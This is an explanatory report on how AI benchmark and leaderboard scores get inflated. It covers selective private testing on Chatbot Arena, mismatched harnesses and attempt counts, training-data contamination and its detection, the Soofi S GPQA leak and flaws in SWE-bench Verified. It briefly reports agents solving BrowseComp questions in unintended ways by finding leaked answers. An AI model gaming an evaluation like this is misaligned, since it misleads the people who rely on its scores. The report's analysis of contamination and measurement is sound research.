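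LMArena is right that nobody should read the result as a gain in Arena points, because a high correlation among models trained in ordinary ways may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena conversations. The experiment is still good evidence that such data can improve answers to Arena-like questions without improving general knowledge. It is a clear case of training on the test task, though the paper doesn't show that any large company did the same. LMArena saw little wrong with the practice. It argued that if testing and data help models to suit millions of people, "that's a positive thing", The Decoder reported.

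In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which gives the lower score as 1054, replied that the error bars overlapped and the gap was ordinary statistical noise.

The 17-point gap was almost certainly due to chance. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points either way. If these were 95% intervals, the standard error of the difference was about 15 points, and two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But this does not refute the paper's complaint that a company with several entries can keep the lucky score and drop the unlucky one.

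The paper also reports a test of two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is harder to explain by chance, although the paper reports the extreme ends of the scores, which would exaggerate the gap.

**Retired models.** LMArena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, including 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. Bradley-Terry ratings are reliable only if models compete under similar conditions, but the share of Arena questions in English fell from over 80% in 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025. A model retired early kept a rating based on the older mix of questions, and in the paper's simulation this also changed the order of the remaining models. LMArena agreed to mark retired models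 clearly.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* went on to appear at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where its abstract refers to Meta only as "one provider".

### How much does the best of 27 gain?

The sharpest disagreement was over how much private testing raised a model's score. Singh and colleagues estimated this by simulation, but their paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the body gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena said that the true effect was around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

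Suppose a company tests *N* variants that are all equally good, with a true score of 1200. Each measured score is 1200 plus some luck, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 10 points. The company keeps the highest score. On average it will be

1200 + σ*m*(*N*), where *m*(*N*) = *N* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*.

Here φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal, and *m*(*N*) is the average of the largest of *N* random draws from it. *m*(27) is about 2.0, so the top-scoring variant will look about 20 points better than it is.

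| Variants tested | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The first few variants bring most of the gain. After that, the overstatement depends more on the number of votes for each variant than on the number of variants. If a model faces equally strong opponents whose ratings are well known, the noise in its score is roughly 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, or about 10 points after 1,200 votes. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes for each, the same method gives an overstatement of about 14 points, not far from LMArena's 11. With 1,000 votes for each, it gives about 25.

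The overstatement fades after release, because new votes are unlikely to favor the model by luck as the old ones did. Suppose each of the 27 variants had 1,200 votes and Arena pools the winner's old votes with its new ones. The score will be about 10 points too high after 1,200 new votes, and about 5 after 3,600. If Arena counts only the new votes, the overstatement disappears at once. A benchmark with fixed questions has no such correction. Baidu's 200 submissions were all scored on the same test images, so repeating the test would not have corrected a lucky result.

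Now suppose that the variants really differ, and that their true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 14, and the best of 27 will score about 28 points above the average variant. About half of this lead is luck, which new votes will remove, and the rest is a real difference in how much voters like the model.

The paper's larger figures require differences of this kind. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would need scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than sampling noise would produce after 1,000 votes. LMArena complained that the paper had chosen this spread arbitrarily. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note behind the reply, it also said the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between models. It argued that real differences are "not a problem", since a benchmark is supposed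 to help people find the best model.

That is a fair defence if the company releases the winning variant and if voters reward what users need. Neither condition held very well for Maverick. Private testing also distorts comparisons between companies. In one of the paper's simulations, a company with weaker models on average overtook a better rival because it could choose among many variants and the rival entered only one. The winning variant may well deserve its place, but the ranking is weaker evidence of which company has the better method. Private testing also pushes other companies to test more variants, a kind of competition for rank that theorists have modelled formally.

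### Settings, attempts and borrowed scores

A developer can be just as selective without a leaderboard, by choosing the conditions under which it runs a benchmark. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares four announcements from one week in September 2026. On DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (74.1%), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (73.7%) and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (67.4%). Marie thinks it would be a mistake to conclude from these figures alone that Meta had the best coding model, because the four scores came from agent systems that the companies had run under different and only partly disclosed conditions.

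Companies copied much of each comparison table from other sources. Google and Meta both said they took rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard, and OpenAI's table repeated whole rows from Anthropic's. Marie sees nothing improper in quoting a published score if the source is clear and the test conditions match. The problem arises when a company gives its new model the latest harness, careful tuning and the highest effort setting (which lets a model reason for longer), then compares the result with older or lower-effort scores for its rivals.

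The same model could have very different scores in different companies' announcements:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

On AutomationBench, Meta reported a score for Anthropic's model nearly twice as high as the one Anthropic reported, so these figures don't show a company simply understating its competitors' scores. Marie suspects the discrepancies come from differences in the benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring. SWE-agent, a harness for coding tasks, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without any change to the model.

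A harness can also lower a model's score by mistake. The testing company Artificial Analysis at first marked some of Llama 4's multiple-choice answers wrong because the model had written "The best answer is A" instead of using the expected format. The Decoder reported that after the correction, the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on the company's index. A developer that knows a model's habits will spot errors like this one, and it has more reason to look for errors that hurt its own model than for those that hurt a rival's.

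The number of attempts matters even more. A model that solves a task half the time has about a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts. A company could truthfully report 94% for its own model next to 50% for an equally good rival that had one attempt at each task. Marie lists the sampling method among the details that announcements often leave out.

Arena has begun to include the effort setting in model names. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* for October 2026 lists entries such as "Claude Haiku 5.5 (High)" and "Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max)". Readers can at least see that each score belongs to one setting, which may be slower and more expensive than the one they would use.

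### Arena's rules and its customers

LMArena rewrote its policy soon after the two controversies. LMArena (2025) said that from May 2025, if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The April 30, 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) drops both numbers. Arena now labels the score of any model that a company tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until it has "enough fresh votes". This covers more models than the old rule, but outsiders can no longer check whether Arena has applied it.

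Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules, which address what Meta did fairly directly. The leaderboard accepts only models that the general public can use or will soon be able to use. A developer who wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The model must also be available to the public for at least 30 days. Under these rules, Meta could have kept second place only by releasing the chat-tuned Maverick.

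Arena still lets developers test multiple private variants, limited only by its system's capacity, and shares the results with them privately. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit of perhaps three variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal, but it has started a public list of retired models. When it changed its ranking method, it explained that it now shows the range of ranks that a model's error bars allow. Showing this range should discourage people from reading much into a lead of a few points.

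Private testing was a large part of the site's work in 2025, when LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models. It became a business that September, when the company launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives developers and other firms detailed results from its community of voters. Constantin reports that annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. In October Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

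Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that Arena's customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. TechCrunch has used the word "backers" for the companies that Arena ranks, and has asked Arena's founders about a conflict of interest. The investors named in October were mostly venture funds and included none of the leading AI laboratories, so the laboratories seem to be customers rather than owners.

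Arena still has a conflict of interest. According to the investment research firm Sacra, customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, and they can test unreleased models on the same platform that produces the public ranking. A company that tests 27 variants would normally pay more than one that tests three, so a strict limit on variants would cost Arena money. But Arena can sell evaluations only while people trust its leaderboard, and when it became a company it promised that commercial success would never come at the expense of that trust.

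No one has published evidence that a payment changed a model's rank. Arena has released its ranking code and says anyone can audit the leaderboard with its published data. An auditor could use the code and data to check the calculation, but the public rankings leave out the private variants that a company tested and then dropped.

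## How much can a score rise because the model has seen the test?

Unlike Chatbot Arena, most benchmarks reuse the same questions, and the answers are often on the public web, so a model may have been trained on them. How much this contamination raises a score depends on how many of the questions were in the training data and how well the model memorized them.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of some type of question. A fifth of the benchmark's questions were in its training data, and it gets 95% of those right. Its score will be

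0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%.

More generally, if *a* is the model's accuracy on unseen questions, *m* its accuracy on seen ones and *c* the share it has seen, contamination adds *c*(*m* − *a*) to the score. Here that is 0.2 × 35, or 7 points, enough to overtake a rival that can solve 65% of the questions and has seen none of them. The same leak would add only one point to the score of a model that can solve 90%. The formula assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the rest. Outsiders rarely know *c* or *m*, so researchers have had to estimate the effect in other ways.

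### How the questions reach a model

People copy benchmark questions into code repositories, papers and forum posts, so a developer who collects web text for training will pick up some of the copies. Filtering the text for quality can then increase the copies' share of it. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of French-English models from the research institute Inria, found that the programs developers use to select good web pages tend to give leaked test questions very high marks. If such a filter keeps a tenth of all pages but nearly all the leaked questions, the share of test material in the training data rises almost tenfold.

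A leaked question can appear in training data in different words. For example, a problem about a baker who sells 14 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon could become "A shop sold 14 loaves before noon and double that number later." This version has the same answer but shares almost no phrases with the original, and a German translation would share even fewer.

Developers also have language models write training exercises, often by giving them existing questions to vary. If test questions are among the starting material, the exercises will include altered versions of them, possibly many of each. This can happen even if nobody decided to train on the test.

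A model with web access can also look up the answers during the test. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered its published results for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark on which models search the web for obscure facts. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an improved detection program had flagged 11 questions that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The team still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

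For the best single-agent result, Anthropic marked three flagged answers as wrong without a second attempt, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. This method is harsher, since the rerun shows that a system may be able to solve a question even if it found the answer first. Both corrections are small, but they cover only the cases that the program caught, and an earlier version of the program missed all of them. A developer can repair this kind of contamination by blocking a page and repeating the test, but can't easily remove a question that the model learned in training.

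### Searching for leaks

A developer can search its own training data for overlap with the test. The simplest search looks for *n*-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words or word fragments. OpenAI used this method in its GPT-3 report to separate "clean" questions from "dirty" ones, and many developers have since done the same, as Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues recount in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). The results have varied a good deal. Meta estimated that contamination might have added up to 8 points to Llama 3's score on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of common sense. OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's results.

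Developers also have to decide how much overlap to allow. The makers of Tülu 3, an open model, exclude any training dataset that overlaps with more than 2% of their evaluation suite, according to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026). If the model in the example above had seen 2% of the questions rather than 20%, it would have gained 0.7 points. Several datasets just under the limit could together add more than that, but the project's software can also remove individual matches.

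An *n*-gram search would miss the reworded bakery problem. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) therefore checked its 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 questions from 12 groups of benchmarks for exact matches, then for near-duplicates, then for tasks with the same meaning. The comparison left out the benchmarks' stored answers, so it might not catch a training text that gave away an answer without repeating the question.

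Outsiders who can't see the training data have to look for traces of the test in the model instead. Benchmark makers can help by putting a canary string, which is a long random code, in every file of the benchmark. Developers can then discard any page that contains the string, and outsiders can give the model the first half and see whether it produces the second. If it does, it almost certainly trained on a page that contained the string. But the result doesn't settle whether the model saw the questions, because people often copy questions without the string, and some pages contain the string without any questions.

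An order test checks for signs that a model has seen the benchmark file itself. Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order, which a model that has never seen the file should not favor over any other. An investigator measures the probability that the model assigns to the text of the file as published, then repeats this for 99 random shuffles of the questions. If the model had never seen the file, the published order would get the highest probability of the 100 only 1% of the time. The test misses questions that the model saw one at a time, in another order or with different wording. It also requires the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold.

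In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) put some questions from a dataset into the prompt and measure the model's confidence on others from the same dataset. The examples usually raise the model's confidence if the dataset is new to it, but may lower it if the model trained on the data. Another check is to hide one of the options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. GPT-4 did this for 57% of the MMLU questions in one such test, quoted in *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). That is good evidence that the model had seen many of the questions, although it could have inferred some options from the others.

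None of these methods measures how many points a model gained. For that, researchers need questions that the model can't have seen.

### GSM1k and the use of dates

The best-known attempt is GSM1k, a new version of the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K that the data company Scale AI published in 2024. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a set number of steps, without help from any language model. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing its answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The writers produced 2,108 problems, of which 1,205 passed all the checks and became the final set.

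The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, and the team tested this in several ways. Workers asked to find the one new problem among four old ones picked it 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 problems from the old set and 4.36 from the new one. Two early language models that were not trained on GSM8K scored about the same on both.

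Among the newer models, the largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8%. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. Each set has some 1,200 to 1,300 questions, so a model that solves 80% of both could show a gap of about three points by chance. Chance might therefore explain some of the small drops but not the largest.

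Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops in score on the new problems, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that some of them had partly memorised the test, but most of the variation between models remains unexplained. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

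Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' steady scores. The developers may have kept the test out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The team favours the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The second explanation also fits the formula, since a leak can barely raise the score of a model that can already solve nearly every unseen problem. By June 2024 the top models scored over 95% on GSM8K, so a steady score there doesn't show that the training data was clean.

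A gap between a model's scores on an old test and a new one also doesn't show what caused it. The same gap could appear if the model had memorised a few of the old questions perfectly, if it had seen all of them and retained little, or if it had been trained on thousands of similar problems and never seen the test.

Researchers can check for contamination without writing new questions by comparing a model's accuracy on questions published before its training data ends with its accuracy on later ones. The AIME 2025 mathematics competition took place in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 was trained on web data up to May 2025. The model scored 99.79%, and Anthropic said it had "some concerns that contamination may have inflated this score". A later year's competition would be a cleaner test, though it might be easier or harder. The method also depends on the developer reporting the cut-off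 date honestly, and it can fail if the developer adds newer material in post-training or if the later questions resemble old ones.

### Can a model forget the test?

The formula does not specify how many times a model must see a question before it remembers the answer. Bordt and colleagues trained small models from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks at random points in the training data, some four times and others up to 144 times. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and removed near-duplicates so that no question gave away the answer to another.

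| Parameters | Accuracy on unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four exposures to the test raised the largest model's score by 16 points. In preliminary experiments, a single exposure often added only one or two points, which the team could not reliably distinguish from chance.

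These models had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Google DeepMind recommended in 2022 and named after its Chinchilla model. Developers now use far more data. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on over ten times the Chinchilla amount, and a model trained on that much text can forget test questions it has seen. When Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model on twice the Chinchilla amount, 12 exposures to the test questions added 18 points to its score, but at 15 times the amount they added nothing measurable. In another run, the team put all the test questions early in training. After further training on five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text, the model had lost its advantage even on the questions it had seen 144 times.

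The team also tried this on OLMo-7B, an open model of a more realistic size. Four exposures partway through training raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, the model had lost 87% of that gain, leaving about two points.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step. If η is the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, and λ is the strength of the decay, then the fraction of an early change that survives *T* further steps is about

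exp(−λ(η₁ + η₂ + … + η*_T*)).

With a weight decay of λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, only 0.25% of the change is left after 60,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than weight decay alone would predict, because they were also learning from new text. But developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. At a rate of 0.00001, 94% of the change remains after the same number of steps. A leak near the end should therefore matter much more than the same leak at the start.

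*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found significant forgetting. A small advantage seemed to remain after the heaviest contamination, but the researchers suspect it arose because the groups of questions they compared were not equally hard, rather than because the model remembered the answers.

Both experiments used exact copies of the questions, and nobody has trained a leading commercial model both with and without the leaked questions. Still, the experiments are a good reason not to treat overlap as proof of an inflated score. Wohnig and colleagues cite audits that found over 45% overlap on question-answering benchmarks. Whether that much overlap matters depends on how often the model saw each question, and when.

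### Models contaminated on purpose

Godey and colleagues tested how leaking test data late in training affects scores. They had trained models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on web pages selected for good writing. Developers commonly select pages for educational value instead, which Godey and colleagues think favours benchmark scores. The first version, called Young, scored below most models of its size on benchmarks. But when another language model judged samples of the models' text, Young tended to beat its competitors in French and English.

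The team trained a second version, Pepper, on more material in the style of questions and instructions, including the training sets of some benchmarks. It did not do significantly better than Young, which surprised the team. They then made a third version, Garlic, by continuing Pepper's training on a mixture that contained the test sets themselves.

Garlic's scores were competitive with those of similar models, and its writing became moderately worse. It also did well on benchmarks that the team had kept out of this last stage, which is hard to explain by memorised answers. The model may have become better at benchmark questions in general, or the benchmarks may have had more in common than the team intended.

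Garlic outscored other open models by only a moderate margin, even with test sets making up 75% of the mixture. By contrast, the small models of Bordt and colleagues got about 95% of the questions right after 144 exposures. The two experiments differed in model size, training schedule and much else, and it isn't clear why their results were so different. But a developer could evidently train on the test and still get an unremarkable score, so investigators who look only at record-breaking models will miss some cases.

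### The GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026 a consortium of German research institutes and companies released Soofi S, a model for German and English. At launch, it scored 9.6 points higher than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). The two models have the same architecture, so the consortium credited its training data for the differences between them. On GPQA, at least part of the lead probably came from test questions in that data, which is not what the consortium meant.

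Soofi S had trained on QA-base, a dataset the team had also published. It was meant to contain reworded questions, in English and German, from the training sets of 25 benchmarks. Soon after the release, people looking through it also found reworded questions from the GPQA test, including the Diamond set, along with German machine translations.

In a revised report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirm this and trace the mistake to a label. GPQA has no training set, but Hugging Face gives its only set of questions the default label "train". The team's software selected data by label, so it added the whole test to the training data. The software made the same kind of mistake with TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, but the report doesn't use any of these to evaluate the model.

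The team had tracked benchmark scores during training and noticed nothing odd. In the final phase with the contaminated data, GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Scores also rose by 18.3 points on the coding test HumanEval and by 9.0 on MMLU's science and mathematics questions. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that this is a general problem, because a leak and a real improvement look the same on every measurement developers normally take during training.

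The rise on GPQA Diamond is about 22 questions, and no one has established how many of them were due to the leak. To find out, the team would have to repeat the final phase of training without the leaked questions. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data in that phase, but the model saw it in roughly the last quarter of its training, while the learning rate was falling, so it had little opportunity to forget it.

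The team offered the label as an explanation, "not as an excuse". It removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for all 16 models and published a corrected dataset. It also withdrew a group of supposedly held-out tests because it had included GPQA. According to the report, the other rankings did not change.

Nicolas Flores-Herr of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, a member of the project, argued that the incident shows the value of openness, since outsiders found the leak only because the data was public. His argument is largely fair, because if the consortium had kept QA-base private, critics would have had to rely on the indirect tests, which are weak at detecting reworded and translated questions. The Decoder also reports that ellamind, a company in the consortium, confirmed the model's results on test data that it had withheld from training. This is weaker evidence than an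 independent check, because several of the report's main authors work for ellamind.

The team now checks each dataset against a list based on the benchmark's original publication, and screens its training data for *n*-gram overlap with its tests. Checking the list would have prevented this leak, but the *n*-gram search might have missed it because QA-base contained rewordings and translations.

Soofi S's coding scores also warrant some caution. It beat Olmo 3 32B, another open model, by 73.8% to 63.0% on HumanEval, but lost by 31.0% to 32.1% on LBPP, a coding test designed with contamination in mind. It was also 1.6 points ahead of Nemotron on HumanEval but 7.1 behind on LBPP. But each test has only about 160 problems, and LBPP is much harder, so the reversal could be partly luck, a real difference in what the models do well, or the result of legitimate practice.

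### Practising for the test

Even without the GPQA questions, QA-base gave Soofi S practice on the formats and subjects of 25 benchmarks. This is training on the test task, and a small amount of it can have a large effect. *Task Contamination* (2023) compared two early chatbots, Alpaca and Vicuna, with the LLaMA model on which both were based. One of the tasks was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Vicuna, whose training data contained 33 examples of this task, scored 10.6% higher than LLaMA. Alpaca, whose training data contained none, scored 3.1% higher. The two chatbots differed in other ways, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

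Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect across many models by giving them the same preparation. They first plotted accuracy on MMLU against the computing power used in pre-training, and newer models scored higher than older ones for the same amount of computing. The team then fine-tuned every model, giving each a short extra round of training on the same task-relevant material, and tested it again. This time old and new models followed the same curve, which suggests that the newer models' earlier lead did not come from training methods that taught them more with the same computing power.

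Before this preparation, small models scored little better than guessing on MMLU, and accuracy rose sharply once models passed a certain scale. Researchers call such jumps "emergent" abilities. After equal preparation, accuracy began to rise at much smaller scales, and the jumps Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined largely disappeared. Presumably many of the small models had scored poorly more from lack of practice with this kind of question than from lack of knowledge.

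These results depend on the practice material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that MMLU's training data mostly exercises reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. On reasoning tasks, the same model can score quite differently after fine-tuning on different datasets. In a specialised field like medicine, experts would have to write the practice questions, which would be expensive. The study still supports giving every model the same preparation, but the ranking may depend partly on the preparation chosen.

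Developers have drawn the line between practice and cheating in different places. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* notes that the makers of the Flan collection, an earlier set of training tasks, removed 44 tasks because they were related to MMLU. Yet their data included GSM8K's training set. The paper, like Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, treats training on related tasks as acceptable and counts only leaked questions as contamination.

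There is a good case for this view. A model may know the chemistry and still lose marks because it writes an essay where the scoring code accepts only a letter. Practice removes that obstacle, so the score better reflects the model's knowledge of chemistry. People who sit a driving test or a bar exam also practise on old questions, and few would call it cheating.

It still helps if developers disclose that they trained a model on a test's public questions. Anthropic states that it trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, but did no training specifically for its successor, ARC-AGI-2. The model scored 94.00% on ARC-AGI-1's private questions and 69.17% on ARC-AGI-2's. ARC-AGI-2 is harder, so the gap doesn't measure how much the training raised the ARC-AGI-1 score. But anyone who compares the 94% with another model's score can at least ask whether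 that model was also trained on the public questions.

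## Why did OpenAI abandon two coding benchmarks in 2026?

Coding benchmarks are especially prone to contamination, because many take their tasks from public software projects whose corrected code is also on the web. In February 2026 OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted benchmark that it had created. It advised other developers to use a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July. By then several rival models were beating OpenAI's on SWE-Bench Pro, and some people accused the company of disowning the test because it was losing.

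### A bug report, a patch and hidden tests

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. When a user reports a bug, a programmer may respond with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that usually includes tests to show that it works. Each task consists of a bug report and a copy of the code from just before the fix.

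For example, Django, a toolkit for building websites, used to accept usernames that ended in an invisible line break. The programmer who fixed this changed the end of a search pattern in two places. A model given this task reads the bug report, explores the code and writes its own patch (a set of changes to the files) without seeing the tests.

The benchmark's software then applies the patch and runs the tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The rest passed before the patch and should still pass if it hasn't broken anything they cover. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

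Some of the original tasks were unfair or vague, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. It released these as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

The new version suited launch announcements because the tasks were real bugs, engineers had checked them, and software could grade the answers. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI and Anthropic put the score beside their other headline figures. He also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers that found companies routinely use outside benchmark scores to choose models.

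Developers didn't always run all 500 tasks. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 tasks that don't work reliably on its machines. Leaving them out seems to matter very little, since it would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

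### The February audit

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the tasks, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description.

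The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three separate problems. The task based on it described only one, but the tests covered all three.

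The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it had picked because a model had trouble with them. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Few of those can have tests that reject every reasonable solution, since o3 passed them consistently, but some may have tests that are too lenient. Even 16.4% is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate.

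OpenAI also looked for contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach along the way, while another model judged how much the answers revealed. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one Django bug after seeing a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the username bug and its fix when given only the task's ID.

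These examples show that all three models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI didn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. GPT-5 could also see the correct fix and might have given hints, although OpenAI had another model check for this. A model could also know such a fix without having seen the benchmark, because every later copy of Django contains it. Gemini's answer is harder to explain this way, because the model connected the task number with the text of the report.

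OpenAI found stronger evidence of contamination in GPT-5.2's written reasoning on one Django task. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly specified in the task description. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, and decided to include it. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

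### Why the two errors don't cancel out

Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct work and contamination raises them, but the two errors make each other worse rather than cancelling out. A good model gains little from having seen the answer to a sound task. But if the tests require a name that isn't in the task description, a model that has memorized the name passes, while an equally good model that hasn't seen it fails.

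Suppose the 82 faulty tasks are impossible without prior knowledge of their tests and the other 418 are sound. A model that can solve 90% of the sound tasks and has memorized nothing will pass about 376, for a score of 75%. A second model that is no better at programming but has memorized what the tests require in 31 of the faulty tasks will pass about 407, for a score of 81%.

That gap is as large as the six months of recorded progress. The example doesn't show that the progress came from memory, and the models probably did get better at programming. But near the top of the range, nobody can tell from the score how much of a gain came from memory and how much from better programming. OpenAI went further, saying that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real-world software development. It said that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it,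 but it published no estimate of how many points this added to their scores.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended the public part of SWE-Bench Pro instead. It had found less contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. Researchers at Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, had described SWE-Bench Pro in a paper the previous September. The test has 1,865 tasks in public, held-out and commercial sets, according to the software company Tessl. The public set contains 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

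The day after OpenAI made its recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged developers not to switch. Its author had examined 100 random tasks with help from Claude and found that many tests barely checked the intended feature. One test required the wrong answer, "false", when checking whether the number 3 was absent from a list that contained 5, 3.14159 and 4. The original programmer later corrected this mistake, but the benchmark had copied the earlier version. A reader who said they had audited the whole set later commented that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

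In May the start-up Datacurve published its own check of SWE-Bench Pro, described in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times on 30 random tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch worked. According to the model's judgments, the benchmark's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of 1.1% and 0.3%.

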